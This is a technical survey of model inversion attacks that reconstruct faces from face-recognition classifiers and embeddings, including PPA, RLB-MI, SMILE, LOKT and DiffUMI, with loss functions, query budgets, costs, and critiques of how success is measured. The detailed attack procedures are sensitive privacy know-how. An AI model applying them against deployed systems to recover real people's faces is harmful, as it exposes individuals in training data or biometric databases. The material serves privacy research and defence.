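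Doubling the logits can make the slope of the cross-entropy loss about 23 times smaller, but it only halves the slope of the Poincaré loss used in Plug & Play Attacks (PPA). When Struppek and colleagues put cross-entropy back into PPA, attack accuracy fell from 94% to 76%.

Nguyen and colleagues solved the same problem more simply, by maximising the logit itself:

$$L_{\text{logit}}(x) = -f_y(x) + \lambda\,\|F(x) - F_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

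The slope of the first term with respect to the target's logit is −1 at any score. The logit is the product of the image's features $F(x)$ and the target class's weights, so the search could raise it without limit by making the features larger. The second term prevents this by keeping the features close to $F_{\text{ref}}$, a reference the attacker estimates from public data.

Their argument for this loss, which did not concern fading, was that the ordinary identity loss falls either when the target's logit rises or when everyone else's logits fall. So a face can lower the loss by becoming less like Peter and David without becoming any more like Simon. That is enough for classification, but an attacker who wants Simon's face needs its features to be close to Simon's.

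They also found that reconstructions can overfit the target model, fitting quirks of its weights instead of the person's features. Of 1,500 KED-MI reconstructions, 27% had a low identity loss on the target model but a high one on another classifier of the same people. An attacker has no such second classifier, so Nguyen and colleagues made substitutes. They trained three smaller networks to imitate the target model's scores on public photographs, then averaged the loss over all four networks. The combination of the logit loss and the imitators is called LOMMA, and it can be added to any of the attacks. The 2023 figures for CelebA show the effect of each part:

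| Attack and target model | Original | Logit loss | Imitators | Both (LOMMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI, ResNet-152 | 31% | 79% | 61% | 82% |
| KED-MI, ResNet-152 | 81% | 92% | 85% | 93% |
| GMI, face.evoLve | 27% | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| KED-MI, face.evoLve | 81% | 93% | 85% | 93% |

On ResNet-152, GMI with the logit loss scored almost as well as the original KED-MI, which requires the attacker to train a special GAN for each target model. GMI's plain generator could evidently produce most of the faces, but the attack was failing to find them with the old loss.

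### PPA's three stages

PPA also changes the steps before and after the search. To choose starting points for each target person, the attacker draws 2,000 random latent vectors, turns them into $w$ vectors and generates a face from each. The target model scores every face and its mirror image, and the attacker keeps the 200 vectors with the highest average score for the target. The search then starts from faces that already resemble the person a little, at least by the target model's scores.

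The second stage adjusts those 200 vectors by gradient descent on the Poincaré loss. At every step, the attacker crops each generated face to match the framing of the private photographs, then takes a random crop and resizes it before giving it to the target model. An image that scores well only in one exact position will do badly at the next step, so the search favours features that still score well after small shifts.

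By the end, almost all 200 faces score close to 100%, so their scores no longer separate good reconstructions from bad ones. In the third stage, the attacker cuts 100 random patches from each face, stretches them to the model's input size, averages the target's score over them, and keeps the 50 faces with the highest averages. The three misleading faces that had scored close to 100% averaged nearly zero in this test.

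Struppek and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing or replacing it in an attack on a FaceScrub classifier:

| Version of PPA | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94% |
| Without the selection of starting points | 90% |
| Without random crops during the search | 92% |
| Without the crop that matches the private framing | 84% |
| Without the final selection | 80% |
| With the ordinary identity loss | 76% |
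| With another generator, BigGAN | 58% |

Generator quality mattered most, though Struppek and colleagues thought better training settings would have improved their BigGAN. The final selection discards the worst three quarters of the images, which adds 14 points without improving any of them. An attacker can do this without private data, so the gain is real, but a PPA score that includes this step is not comparable with the score of an attack that keeps every image.

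PPA was also fast. On a single graphics processor, it produced 200 reconstructions of a person in about five minutes, while the variational attack needed 35 minutes to two hours just to fit its distribution for one person. In a direct comparison, PPA reached 88% and the variational attack 62%. Both used the same StyleGAN2, so the difference must have come from the loss, the random crops and the selection steps.

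### Cleaning the gradient

Peng and colleagues showed that the generator filters noise out of the gradient by keeping only the part along its surface of possible images. They also measured how much of the gradient is kept in the stronger attacks, using an alignment score, which is the cosine of the angle between the pixel gradient and that surface.

For PPA's StyleGAN, with 512 latent numbers and images 224 pixels square, a random direction has an alignment score of about 0.058. The real gradients scored only slightly higher. Squaring the score gives the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the surface, so a score of 0.058 means about 0.3%. PLG-MI's gradients were better aligned than those of GMI or KED-MI, which Peng and colleagues suggest may partly explain its strength.

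Peng and colleagues retrained a face classifier with an extra reward for gradients that run closer to the surface on which realistic images lie, and found that classifiers become more vulnerable when their gradients do so. They estimated the surface with a component of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A random direction would score about 0.14 for alignment with that estimate.

| Classifier | Alignment in training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
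|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.18 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Retrained, A | 0.25 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Retrained, B | 0.34 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| Retrained, C | 0.41 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Classifiers A and B became slightly easier to attack even though they recognised faces less accurately. This is modest evidence, because the gain is at most three points and comes from one attack on each classifier. Classifier C seems to have lost too much accuracy for the better alignment to help.

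Peng and colleagues also used this idea in an attack, AlignMI, which needs no retraining. The attacker computes the gradient at 50 slightly altered versions of an image, rather than at a single image, and averages the results. Averaging largely cancels the noise that differs between versions and keeps the part of the gradient they share. The alterations are either random noise added to the image or small crops, flips and rotations.

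With crops, flips and rotations, PPA's attack accuracy rose from 82% to 94% on a FaceScrub ResNet-18 and from 86% to 91% on a CelebA one. Adding noise raised accuracy by only two to five points in tests on high-resolution images, probably because classifiers are not trained on noisy photographs. The attack took 1.5 to 3 times as long. With KED-MI on smaller images, averaging often changed nothing or made the results slightly worse.

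The averaged gradients aligned better with the surface, as the theory predicts. But averaging over crops and rotations also penalises faces that score well in only one position, and PPA's random crops do the same. The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from each effect.

### How the attacks compare

Accuracies from separate papers are hard to compare because the target models, public data and selection steps differ. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) ran most of the attacks in one setting, with FaceScrub as private data, FFHQ as public data, and five reconstructions per person. It left the variational attack out of the main comparison because that attack takes so long. Besides attack accuracy, it reported the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images differs from real photographs, so a lower score is better.

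| Attack | Accuracy, 64×64 | FID, 64×64 | Accuracy, 224×224 | FID, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 15% | 92 | 7% | 120 |
| KED-MI | 40% | 61 | 25% | 125 |
| GMI with LOMMA | 56% | 62 | 74% | 111 |
| KED-MI with LOMMA | 71% | 62 | 63% | 103 |
| PLG-MI | 99.8% | 74 | 93% | 118 |
| PPA | 84% | 31 | 91% | 46 |
| IF-GMI | 80% | 33 | 82% | 48 |

PLG-MI had the highest accuracy at both sizes, but its images were much less realistic than PPA's, especially at the larger size. Near-perfect accuracy with poor realism gives some reason to doubt the evaluator's results. IF-GMI did not beat PPA on accuracy, although its 224-pixel results were slightly closer to the real photographs by the measure of a separate face-recognition network. The extra freedom of searching inside the generator brought no clear benefit here.

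Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps, are an alternative to GANs. Qiu and colleagues concentrated on GAN-based attacks, so their results don't show whether a diffusion model would be a better prior. A diffusion model would make the search slower, because each gradient would have to pass back through many steps instead of one run of a generator. Peng and colleagues used part of Stable Diffusion only to estimate the surface of natural images, and kept GANs for the attacks.

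Researchers still treat StyleGAN as the standard prior for testing face classifiers. In October 2026, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) used PPA and IF-GMI, both with a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. In November, *Confidently Wrong* used PPA and PPDG. Against classifiers without any defence, it reported these attack accuracies:

| Private data | Target model | PPA | PPDG |
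|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 86% | 87% |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-121 | 90% | 96% |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 73% | 78% |
| CelebA | DenseNet-121 | 65% | 71% |

Fine-tuning the generator on its own results added one to six points to a four-year-old attack. The Poincaré loss has not entirely removed the problem of fading gradients. On some defended models, the score still reaches its maximum early, and the gradient shrinks while the generated face is far from the target.

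## What if the attacker sees only the model's outputs?

Every attack described so far computes gradients, which requires the target model's weights. With black-box or label-only access, an attacker can still make faces with a generator, but doesn't know which way to change the latent vector. They can search by trial and error, or train their own model on the target model's outputs and use its gradients instead.

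*From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a commercial face-recognition query at $0.001 or more, so an attack that needs 100,000 queries costs at least $100. It adds that a provider can easily notice a long run of requests containing nearly the same face.

### Searching with scores

MIRROR, a 2022 attack, uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a set of latent vectors, drops those whose faces score badly for the target person, and recombines and alters the rest to make the next set. Li and colleagues count 100,000 queries for a pool of generated faces that is reused for every target, then 20,000 for each person.

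Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, trained an agent to choose the latent vectors. Their attack, RLB-MI, gives the agent a random latent vector $s$, and the agent answers with another vector $a$. The attack then moves to

$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,a$$

and pays the agent a reward computed from the target model's scores:

$$R = 2\log p_y(G(s')) + 2\log p_y(G(a)) + 8\log \max\Big\{10^{-7},\; p_y(G(s')) - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(G(s'))\Big\}$$

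The first two terms grow with the target person's score, and the third grows with the target's lead over the runner-up. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is zero, so $s'$ and $a$ are the same vector. A face that scores 50% for the target and 20% for the runner-up then gets a reward of about −12, and one that scores 90% and 5% gets about −2. If anyone else outscores the target, the third term is fixed at −129, but the first two still change with the target's score, so the agent can detect whether it is getting closer.

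The agent trains for 40,000 rounds per person. Li and colleagues count two queries per round, one for each image in the reward, which makes 80,000 per person. When $\alpha$ is zero, the two images are identical, so an attacker who sent each image only once would need about 40,000 queries.

On the ResNet-152 classifier trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, RLB-MI, which sees only the model's scores, reached 80% attack accuracy, compared with 30% for GMI and 77% for KED-MI, which are both white-box attacks. Scores cannot contain more information than the weights that produce them, so the white-box attacks must have made poor use of the weights. This fits the earlier finding that a better loss function alone greatly improves GMI.

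Training the agent for longer does not always help. Against a classifier of 50 people, attack accuracy peaked at about 25,000 rounds and then fell, because the agent had begun to overfit the target model. A real attacker has no evaluator, so they could not tell when accuracy had peaked. *PPO-MI*, a 2025 attack, also trains an agent to adjust the latent vector based on the scores.

### Training on the scores

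In 2019 Yang and colleagues used public photographs to train a network that reconstructs a photograph from the target model's list of scores for it. The attacker needs only one query per public photograph. To reconstruct the target person's face, the attacker gives the network an invented list with 100% for that person and zero for everyone else. In Han and colleagues' tests on the three CelebA classifiers, only 4% to 11% of these reconstructions succeeded.

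Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction Exposes Your Face*, blamed the small network, which had only three or four layers, and the invented list, which lacks the many small scores that show how a face resembles other people in a real list. Their attack, P2I, uses an encoder to turn each list into inputs for a ready-made StyleGAN, with one $w$ vector for each layer of the generator. The encoder learns from the public photographs that score highest for each private person.

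To reconstruct a target person, the attacker takes the strangers' photographs that score highest for the target, slightly raises the target's score in each photograph's list of scores, and encodes each list as a $w$ vector. The attacker then averages the vectors, giving more weight to confident predictions. A stranger who scores high for the target probably shares some of the target's features, and the average combines features from several strangers. With FFHQ as public data, the attack reached 49% accuracy on a CelebA classifier. The same encoder scored zero when given the invented list. The white-box attack PLG-MI scored 85% in the same test.

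P2I queries the target model only to score the public images, so the number of queries it needs hardly depends on the number of targets. Liu and colleagues used 130,000 queries to attack 300 people.

### When the model knows thousands of people

Most of these experiments used classifiers that recognise 1,000 people or fewer. Li and colleagues attacked downloaded face-recognition models that recognise from 2,622 to 10,575 people each. They made 20,000 faces with a generator trained on CelebA and sent them to a model that recognises 8,631 people. The model assigned no faces to 66% of those people and far more than an equal share to a few others. Doubling the number of faces barely changed this, because the generator kept producing the same kinds of face.

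The SMILE attack makes better use of a small sample. The attacker downloads a face-recognition network trained on other people and retrains its last two layers to imitate the target model's scores on 2,500 generated faces. Three copies of these layers are trained together, with a penalty for agreeing too closely. The training also gives extra weight to faces of rarely predicted people, counting how often each person appears among the model's top ten guesses rather than only in first place.

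The imitation is poor. In one test it recognised 20% of real photographs of the private people, compared with 7% for an imitation trained in the ordinary way. But the attacker has the imitation's weights, so a white-box attack on it can produce a starting face for each target. A gradient-free search then improves that face with 1,000 queries to the real model. Attacking one target takes 3,500 queries, which cost $3.50 at the price above, and attacking 50 targets takes 52,500.

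Li and colleagues tested SMILE against a ResNet-50 that distinguishes 8,631 people, using FFHQ faces as public data. SMILE succeeded 69% or 74% of the time, depending on the network used to imitate the target. RLB-MI succeeded 63% of the time and MIRROR 45%, while PPA, which uses the target's weights, reached 98%. Each test covered only 49 people, so the gap between 69% and 63% amounts to three faces. SMILE's clear advantage is needing fewer queries to the target. On another dataset, some of RLB-MI's successes were badly distorted faces that the evaluation model still classified as the right person.

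### When the model returns only a name

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents BREP-MI, an attack that works without scores by using the few changes to a face that alter its label. It is based on the idea that a face is more typical of a person the farther it lies from the boundary where the model would name someone else.

The attacker generates random faces until the model gives one of them the target's label. Around its latent vector $z$, the attacker picks 32 random points on a sphere of radius $R$, generates a face from each, and asks for the labels. The next step is

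$$z \leftarrow z + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R\,u_n)\,u_n,$$

where $N$ is 32, $u_n$ is the direction of point $n$, and $\alpha$ now sets the step size. $\Phi$ is −1 if the face has lost the target's label and 0 if it has kept it. Suppose the latent vector had only two numbers and the attacker tried four points, to the north, south, east and west. If only the eastern face loses the label, the step goes west. If all the faces keep the label, the attacker makes the sphere 1.3 times larger and tries again, and the search ends when no larger sphere will fit.

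Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier the average step aligns more closely with the true gradient as the sphere grows. For a neural network, the estimate improves up to a certain radius and then gets worse. Their experiment followed this pattern. The first faces, at radius 2, were right for 23% of targets. Accuracy rose to 72% at radius 7.4 and to 80% at radius 12.6 among the targets that reached it, then fell for the few that went further.

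In its original tests, BREP-MI reached 72% attack accuracy on ResNet-152, against 83% for KED-MI, which uses the model's weights. The original paper reports 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, but *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) reports about 18 million queries for the standard set of 300 people, or 60,000 each. The stopping rule probably explains much of the gap, because the search gives up on a radius only after 1,000 failed rounds, which alone take 32,000 queries.

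Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, LOKT, trains a surrogate on the target model's labels and runs a white-box attack on the surrogate instead of searching the target model. Training the surrogate on public photographs labelled by the target model works badly (6% attack accuracy in their test), because few strangers resemble some of the private people. LOKT therefore trains a conditional GAN, like PLG-MI's, that makes a face for a requested private person, which the target model then labels. The discriminator learns to tell generated faces from public photographs and to predict the target model's labels. The generator learns to make faces that the discriminator assigns to the requested person, so it gradually supplies examples of people whom the public photographs hardly cover. With the discriminator as the surrogate, the same white-box attack reached 42% accuracy. Training three further networks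 on the generated faces and using a stronger attack raised this to 94%.

An attacker can use a surrogate trained only on labels to predict which faces the target model would score highly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to neural networks learning simple, common patterns first. The surrogate becomes confident early about the most typical images of each person's face, and the target model is usually confident about the same ones.

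LOKT takes 12.7 million queries, nearly all of them to train the GAN, whether the attacker targets one person or 300. BREP-MI takes fewer queries if the attacker targets fewer than about 210 people.

### How much the weights are worth

The table compares the attacks on classifiers trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, with other CelebA faces as public data. Liu and colleagues collected the figures, including the query totals for 300 people.

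| Attack | What the attacker sees | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Weights | 19% | 30% | 25% | – |
| KED-MI | Weights | 70% | 77% | 74% | – |
| PLG-MI | Weights | 97% | 100% | 99% | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Scores | 8% | 4% | 11% | – |
| MIRROR | Scores | 41% | 57% | 53% | 1.9 million |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 66% | 80% | 79% | 36 million |
| P2I | Scores | 72% | 87% | 83% | 0.13 million |
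| BREP-MI | Label | 58% | 73% | 72% | 18 million |
| LOKT | Label | 87% | 92% | 94% | 12.7 million |

Li and colleagues' counts would give 6.1 million for MIRROR and 24 million for RLB-MI, so the last column is only a rough guide.

LOKT uses less information than the score-based attacks but outperforms all of them. An attacker with scores could ignore them and run LOKT, so the score-based attacks were not yet using all the information they had. LOKT is only 5 to 10 points behind PLG-MI, the white-box attack that it runs on its surrogates. For a classifier of this size, withholding the weights mostly increases the number of queries the attack needs. When Liu and colleagues limited LOKT's queries, its accuracy dropped to between 45% and 60%.

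Classifiers with many classes are harder to attack when the attacker sees only labels. BREP-MI cannot start until a random face receives the target's label. In Li and colleagues' model of 8,631 people, more than half of the labels never came up among 40,000 random faces. An attacker limited to few queries can still target the people whose labels do come up. Li and colleagues attacked such people using surrogate models trained on 2,500 labels, and succeeded with 16% to 39% of them.

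Some people are exposed whichever public data the attacker has. Li and colleagues generated 2,500 faces with a generator trained on CelebA and 2,500 with one trained on FFHQ, then listed the 300 people whose labels came up most often in each set. The two lists had 47 people in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

### Recovering a face from its embedding

A classifier with one class per person has to be retrained whenever someone joins. According to *DiffUMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), modern face-recognition systems instead turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for photographs of the same person. The system stores the embedding when someone enrols and later compares it with the embedding of a new photograph. Such a system can recognise people who were never in its training data, and it has no list of classes to attack.

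An attacker who obtains a stored embedding can try to turn it back into a face, which biometrics researchers call template inversion. This reveals the face that someone submitted to the system rather than the photographs that trained the model, so its victims are different from those of the privacy breaches above.

In their 2023 attack, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel train a network to turn a face-recognition model's embeddings into latent vectors for a pretrained StyleGAN, which then generates a portrait. The attacker has to train a new network for each face-recognition model.

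DiffUMI needs no training because it uses a diffusion model that already generates faces from random noise. The attacker prepares 1,000 noise samples that produce clear faces, computes the embedding of each face, and keeps the three closest to the stolen embedding. With access to the attacked model's weights, the attacker then adjusts the noise by gradient steps to bring each face's embedding closer to the stolen one. The search stops when the two embeddings are as similar as those of the two most similar real photographs in a reference set. Gains beyond that point mostly come from distortions that fool only the attacked model.

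Wang and colleagues tested this on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset that was not used to train the face-recognition models or the generator. An attack succeeded if a model matched the reconstruction to a different photograph of the same person. When they attacked ArcFace, a widely used model, three other face-recognition models matched 93% of the reconstructions on average. A 2024 attack by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel reached 54% in the same test. Another attack by the two researchers and a colleague uses a plain image-generating network instead of a GAN. It also reached about 94%, but its pictures were small and blurred. The choice of generator therefore seems to affect how real the portrait looks more than whether a machine can match it.

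Ten volunteers also tried to match a reconstruction to the right person among three candidates. They succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The model in this test, PartialFace, was designed to resist inversion.

Attackers without the weights can run DiffUMI by querying the model for embeddings. Wang and colleagues report that this is slightly less accurate and takes much more computation. The attacker needs both the victim's embedding and continued access to the model that made it. A stolen database provides the embedding, but a system that answers only "match" or "no match" provides neither.

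### What each attack assumes

In all the experiments with classifiers, the researchers ran the target models themselves, so the attacks never had to get past a provider's query limits or abuse detection. Attackers also have to know which class corresponds to the person they are targeting. A service that returns names reveals this, but if it returns only class numbers, an attacker may reconstruct a face without knowing whose it is. Providers can also round or hide the scores, though LOKT and BREP-MI don't need them.

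| Attack | Access | Public data and tools | Queries | Class list | Deployed systems that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI, PPA and other white-box attacks | Weights | Similar photographs or a ready-made face generator | None to a service | Target's class | Classifiers with published weights |
| MIRROR, RLB-MI | Score for every class | Face generator | 120,000 and 80,000 for one person | Target's class | Services that return all scores and tolerate heavy use |
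| P2I | Score for every class | Public faces and StyleGAN | 130,000 in total | Target's class | Services that return all scores |
| SMILE | Score for every class | Face generator and a face-recognition network trained on other people | 3,500 for one person, 52,500 for 50 | Target's class | Services that return all scores, even with fairly tight limits |
| BREP-MI | Label | Generator trained on public faces | About 60,000 per person | Target's label, which a random face must receive | Services that name a person from a short list |
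| LOKT | Label | Public faces | 12.7 million in total | All classes | Services that name a person from a short list and set no effective limit |
| Template inversion, including DiffUMI | Victim's embedding, plus weights or queries | Face generator | None with the weights, many without | Not needed | Systems that return embeddings or lose their database, if the attacker can also use the model |

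## Do the reconstructions show real people?

Model inversion recovers what a class looks like. Whether this exposes anybody depends on what the class represents and how close the likeness is. Nearly all the accuracies reported so far were measured with a classifier, which can assign an identity to a face that people would not recognise.

### A likeness of a class

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the output of model inversion as a class representative, an image similar in content to the training images but not one of them. NIST treats the recovery of individual training records separately, and its examples use other methods. One recovers training examples from the weights of a two-class network. Another works only if the attacker already has every training record except the one they want.

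How much a reconstruction reveals about an individual depends on how many individuals its class covers. If a class covers only one person, a reconstruction of it exposes that person. A perfect reconstruction of a "husky" class shows a typical husky and reveals nothing about any particular dog. A class of three patients with a rare disease would fall in between.

A model's classes can themselves be secret, since an enemy who captures a military classifier may want to know what it was built to recognise. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, attacked classifiers of everyday objects and of military vehicles. They had image-captioning models describe the reconstructions, and measured how often the captions led to the right class name. In the test on everyday objects, an evaluator classified the reconstructions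 from the VGG16 network least accurately, yet VGG16 had the highest combined risk score because the captions revealed its classes.

### How researchers score a reconstruction

Attack accuracy is measured with an evaluator, a classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target model. The evaluator can only choose among the people in that data, so with FaceScrub it picks one of 530 names whatever the picture shows. A face with the targeted person's hairline and eyebrows may get that person's name because nobody else on the list is closer, even if the person's friends would not recognise it.

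Feature distance does not require a fixed list of identities. A face-recognition network extracts features from the reconstruction and from the target's real photographs, and the researcher measures the distance between them. A smaller distance means a closer likeness, but it does not provide a cutoff for deciding whether two faces belong to the same person.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) summarises the features of the reconstructions, and those of a set of real photographs, by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

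$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated. A low FID means the pictures look realistic as a group, but sharp portraits of the wrong people can also have a low FID.

The knowledge extraction score comes from training a new classifier on the reconstructions alone and testing it on the real private photographs. If the new classifier does well, the reconstructions contain information that distinguishes the classes, though a person may not be able to see it.

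### Twenty-seven attacks under a different judge

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* replaced the evaluator with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that takes images and text. The model compared each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and judged whether they showed the same person. The prompt included instructions to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses. Each query cost about $0.0003, or about $21 for 71,880 images.

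They re-scored 27 combinations of attack, target model and data. Gemini accepted about 80% of the reconstructions at best. The table gives a selection.

| Attack | Target model | Private data | Public data | Evaluator | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91% | 28% |
| PPA | MaxViT | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 79% | 30% |
| PPA | MobileNet-V2 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 83% | 47% |
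| IF-GMI | ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 73% | 2% |
| PLG-MI | VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 99% | 74% |
| PLG-MI | VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 89% | 48% |
| KED-MI | VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 73% | 70% |
| KED-MI | VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 42% | 38% |

Take the first row. The evaluator accepted 94.58% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and 90.09% of those that Gemini rejected. Weighting these rates by the two groups' sizes gives the published attack accuracy:

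$$0.2837 \times 0.9458 + 0.7163 \times 0.9009 \approx 0.268 + 0.645 \approx 0.914$$

The evaluator counted about 914 of every 1,000 reconstructions as successes, and Gemini accepted 268 of those, or 29%. Gemini accepted 28% of all the reconstructions, so the evaluator's approval was almost no help in predicting whether Gemini would classify a reconstruction as showing the right person.

The evaluator and Gemini can have similar totals even when they disagree on many individual images. For KED-MI on the VGG16 classifier, with CelebA as public data, their totals differ by less than four points because two kinds of disagreement nearly cancelled out. The evaluator accepted 70% of the images that Gemini rejected, and rejected 25% of those that Gemini accepted.

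Struppek and colleagues reported that PPA reached at least 73% on FaceScrub with a generator trained on works of art (MetFaces). IF-GMI scored about the same here with that generator, but Gemini accepted 2% of its reconstructions. This casts doubt on the earlier finding, and an attacker probably needs a generator trained on real faces.

The choice of judge also changes comparisons between target models. Attack accuracy was 12 points lower on MaxViT than on ResNet-18 by the evaluator's count, but two points higher by Gemini's. The measured benefit of a defence can change too. One defence trains only the later layers of a network on the private photographs. On a ResNet-101 classifier, it cut PPA's attack accuracy from 85% to 34% by the evaluator's count, but only from 29% to 25% by Gemini's.

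### Why an evaluator accepts the wrong face

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* traces the problem to Type I adversarial examples, which are images changed so much that people see something else, although the classifier's answer stays the same. In the usual kind of adversarial example, a change too small for people to notice alters the classifier's answer.

Model inversion can produce Type I examples because it too changes an image until a fixed classifier gives one class a high score. Write $T$ for the target model, $x_y$ for a real photograph of person $y$, $x^r_y$ for the reconstruction and $f_{\text{oracle}}$ for an ideal judge. A failed reconstruction that still fools the target model satisfies

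$$T(x^r_y) = T(x_y) = y, \qquad f_{\text{oracle}}(x^r_y) \neq f_{\text{oracle}}(x_y),$$

which is also the definition of a Type I example. The match follows from how the researchers defined the two terms, so it cannot show why a separate evaluator would be fooled too.

Their experiment is better evidence. They collected the PPA reconstructions that Gemini had rejected, then took the same number of random FFHQ photographs and gave each a random name from FaceScrub. The usual evaluator, an Inception-v3 network, matched 89% of the rejected reconstructions to the target person, but only 0.9% of the random photographs to their assigned names. With a MaxViT evaluator, the figures were 74% and 0.2%. The attack had evidently put something into the images that other classifiers also detected. Those classifiers were trained on the same photographs of the same people as the target model, so they probably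 relied on many of the same patterns.

A reconstruction may carry a visible partial likeness of its target. One with the target's eyebrows and hairline but the wrong nose would fail Gemini's question, yet it could still be the closest match among 530 people. The random photographs contain no trace of the target, so comparing against them cannot distinguish a partial likeness from a hidden pattern. The difference matters for privacy because an attacker with a list of suspects could use a partial likeness.

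### How reliable is Gemini?

On real photographs from FaceScrub, Gemini accepted 94% of pairs that showed the same person and 4% of pairs that did not. On CelebA, the figures were 95% and 8%. Its results on PPA's reconstructions were fairly stable. Using other reference photographs changed the overall acceptance rate by less than a percentage point, rewording the question changed it by about three points, and the newer Gemini 2.5 accepted 29% instead of 28%. ChatGPT-5 refused most queries until the researchers removed the wording about identity, after which it did about as well as Gemini on real photographs.

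Reconstructions are harder to judge than photographs. The researchers took 300 of them from ten setups, had four people judge each one, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 59 of the 62 images in which people saw the right person (95%) and 35 of the 153 in which they did not (23%). It was more lenient overall, accepting about 44% of the images, while people accepted about 29%. The test also left out the other 85 images, which were probably the hardest to judge.

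A further comparison with human judgement found that the standard evaluator wrongly accepted 44% of bad reconstructions, while Gemini wrongly accepted 15%. This supports the claim that evaluators inflate success, but 44% is about half the 90% rate that Gemini's verdicts implied for PPA on ResNet-18.

The error rates from the two human comparisons cannot both apply to that attack. If Gemini wrongly accepted 23% of the bad images, the true success rate would be about 8%. If the evaluator wrongly accepted only 44% of them, at least 85% of the images would have to be good for attack accuracy to reach 91%. The error rates must differ a good deal between setups. The 28% is strong evidence that the published 91% is too high, but it is a poor estimate of the true figure.

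### The same pictures under a second evaluator

Classifiers use both robust and non-robust features to predict a class. Robust features, such as the shape of a jaw, survive tiny changes to the image, whereas non-robust features are easily disrupted and people cannot see them. Adversarial training pushes a network towards robust features by slightly altering each training image in the way that most increases the network's error, then training the network to classify the altered image correctly.

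*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* tests the evaluator itself. The researchers ran PPA against several ResNet-152 classifiers and scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary Inception-v3 evaluator and an adversarially trained one. The table gives the attack accuracy from each evaluator.

| How the target model was trained | FaceScrub, ordinary evaluator | FaceScrub, robust evaluator | CelebA, ordinary evaluator | CelebA, robust evaluator |
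|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Mild adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

On FaceScrub, the ordinary evaluator ranks the undefended model as the leakiest and the strongly trained one as the safest. The robust evaluator roughly reverses that order. Better recognition does not explain the reversal, since the robust evaluator identified fewer real photographs than the ordinary one on both FaceScrub (93.3% against 96.9%) and CelebA (83.4% against 91.2%).

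According to the researchers, evaluators can err in both directions. An ordinarily trained model relies partly on non-robust features, so an attack on it can fill a face with patterns that an ordinary evaluator recognises but a person cannot see, which inflates the score. An adversarially trained model relies on the visible structure of the face, so an attack on it brings out that structure but few of the non-robust features that the ordinary evaluator also uses. The evaluator then misses faces that may be good likenesses.

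The explanation fits FaceScrub better than CelebA, where the undefended model's score rose by six points instead of falling. The researchers treat neither evaluator as ground truth, and the robust one may also be biased. It was trained on the same photographs and by the same kind of method as the adversarially trained targets, so it may share their quirks, just as the ordinary evaluator shares those of ordinary models.

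Feature distances measured with FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, partly support the robust evaluator. On FaceScrub, the average distance from the target's real photographs was 0.806 for the undefended model, 0.758 for the mildly trained one and 0.849 for the strongly trained one. The shorter distance under mild adversarial training supports the robust evaluator's result there, and such training does seem to make a model leak more than its ordinary score suggests. The longer distance under strong adversarial training does not support the jump from 43% to 90%. Having people judge those images would help to settle which evaluator is more accurate.

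All these scores come from the standard version of PPA. Most rose when the researchers adapted the attack to the models.

### What regulators count as leakage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The EDPB replied that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

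Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB cites Zhang and colleagues' GAN attack among the research on extraction.

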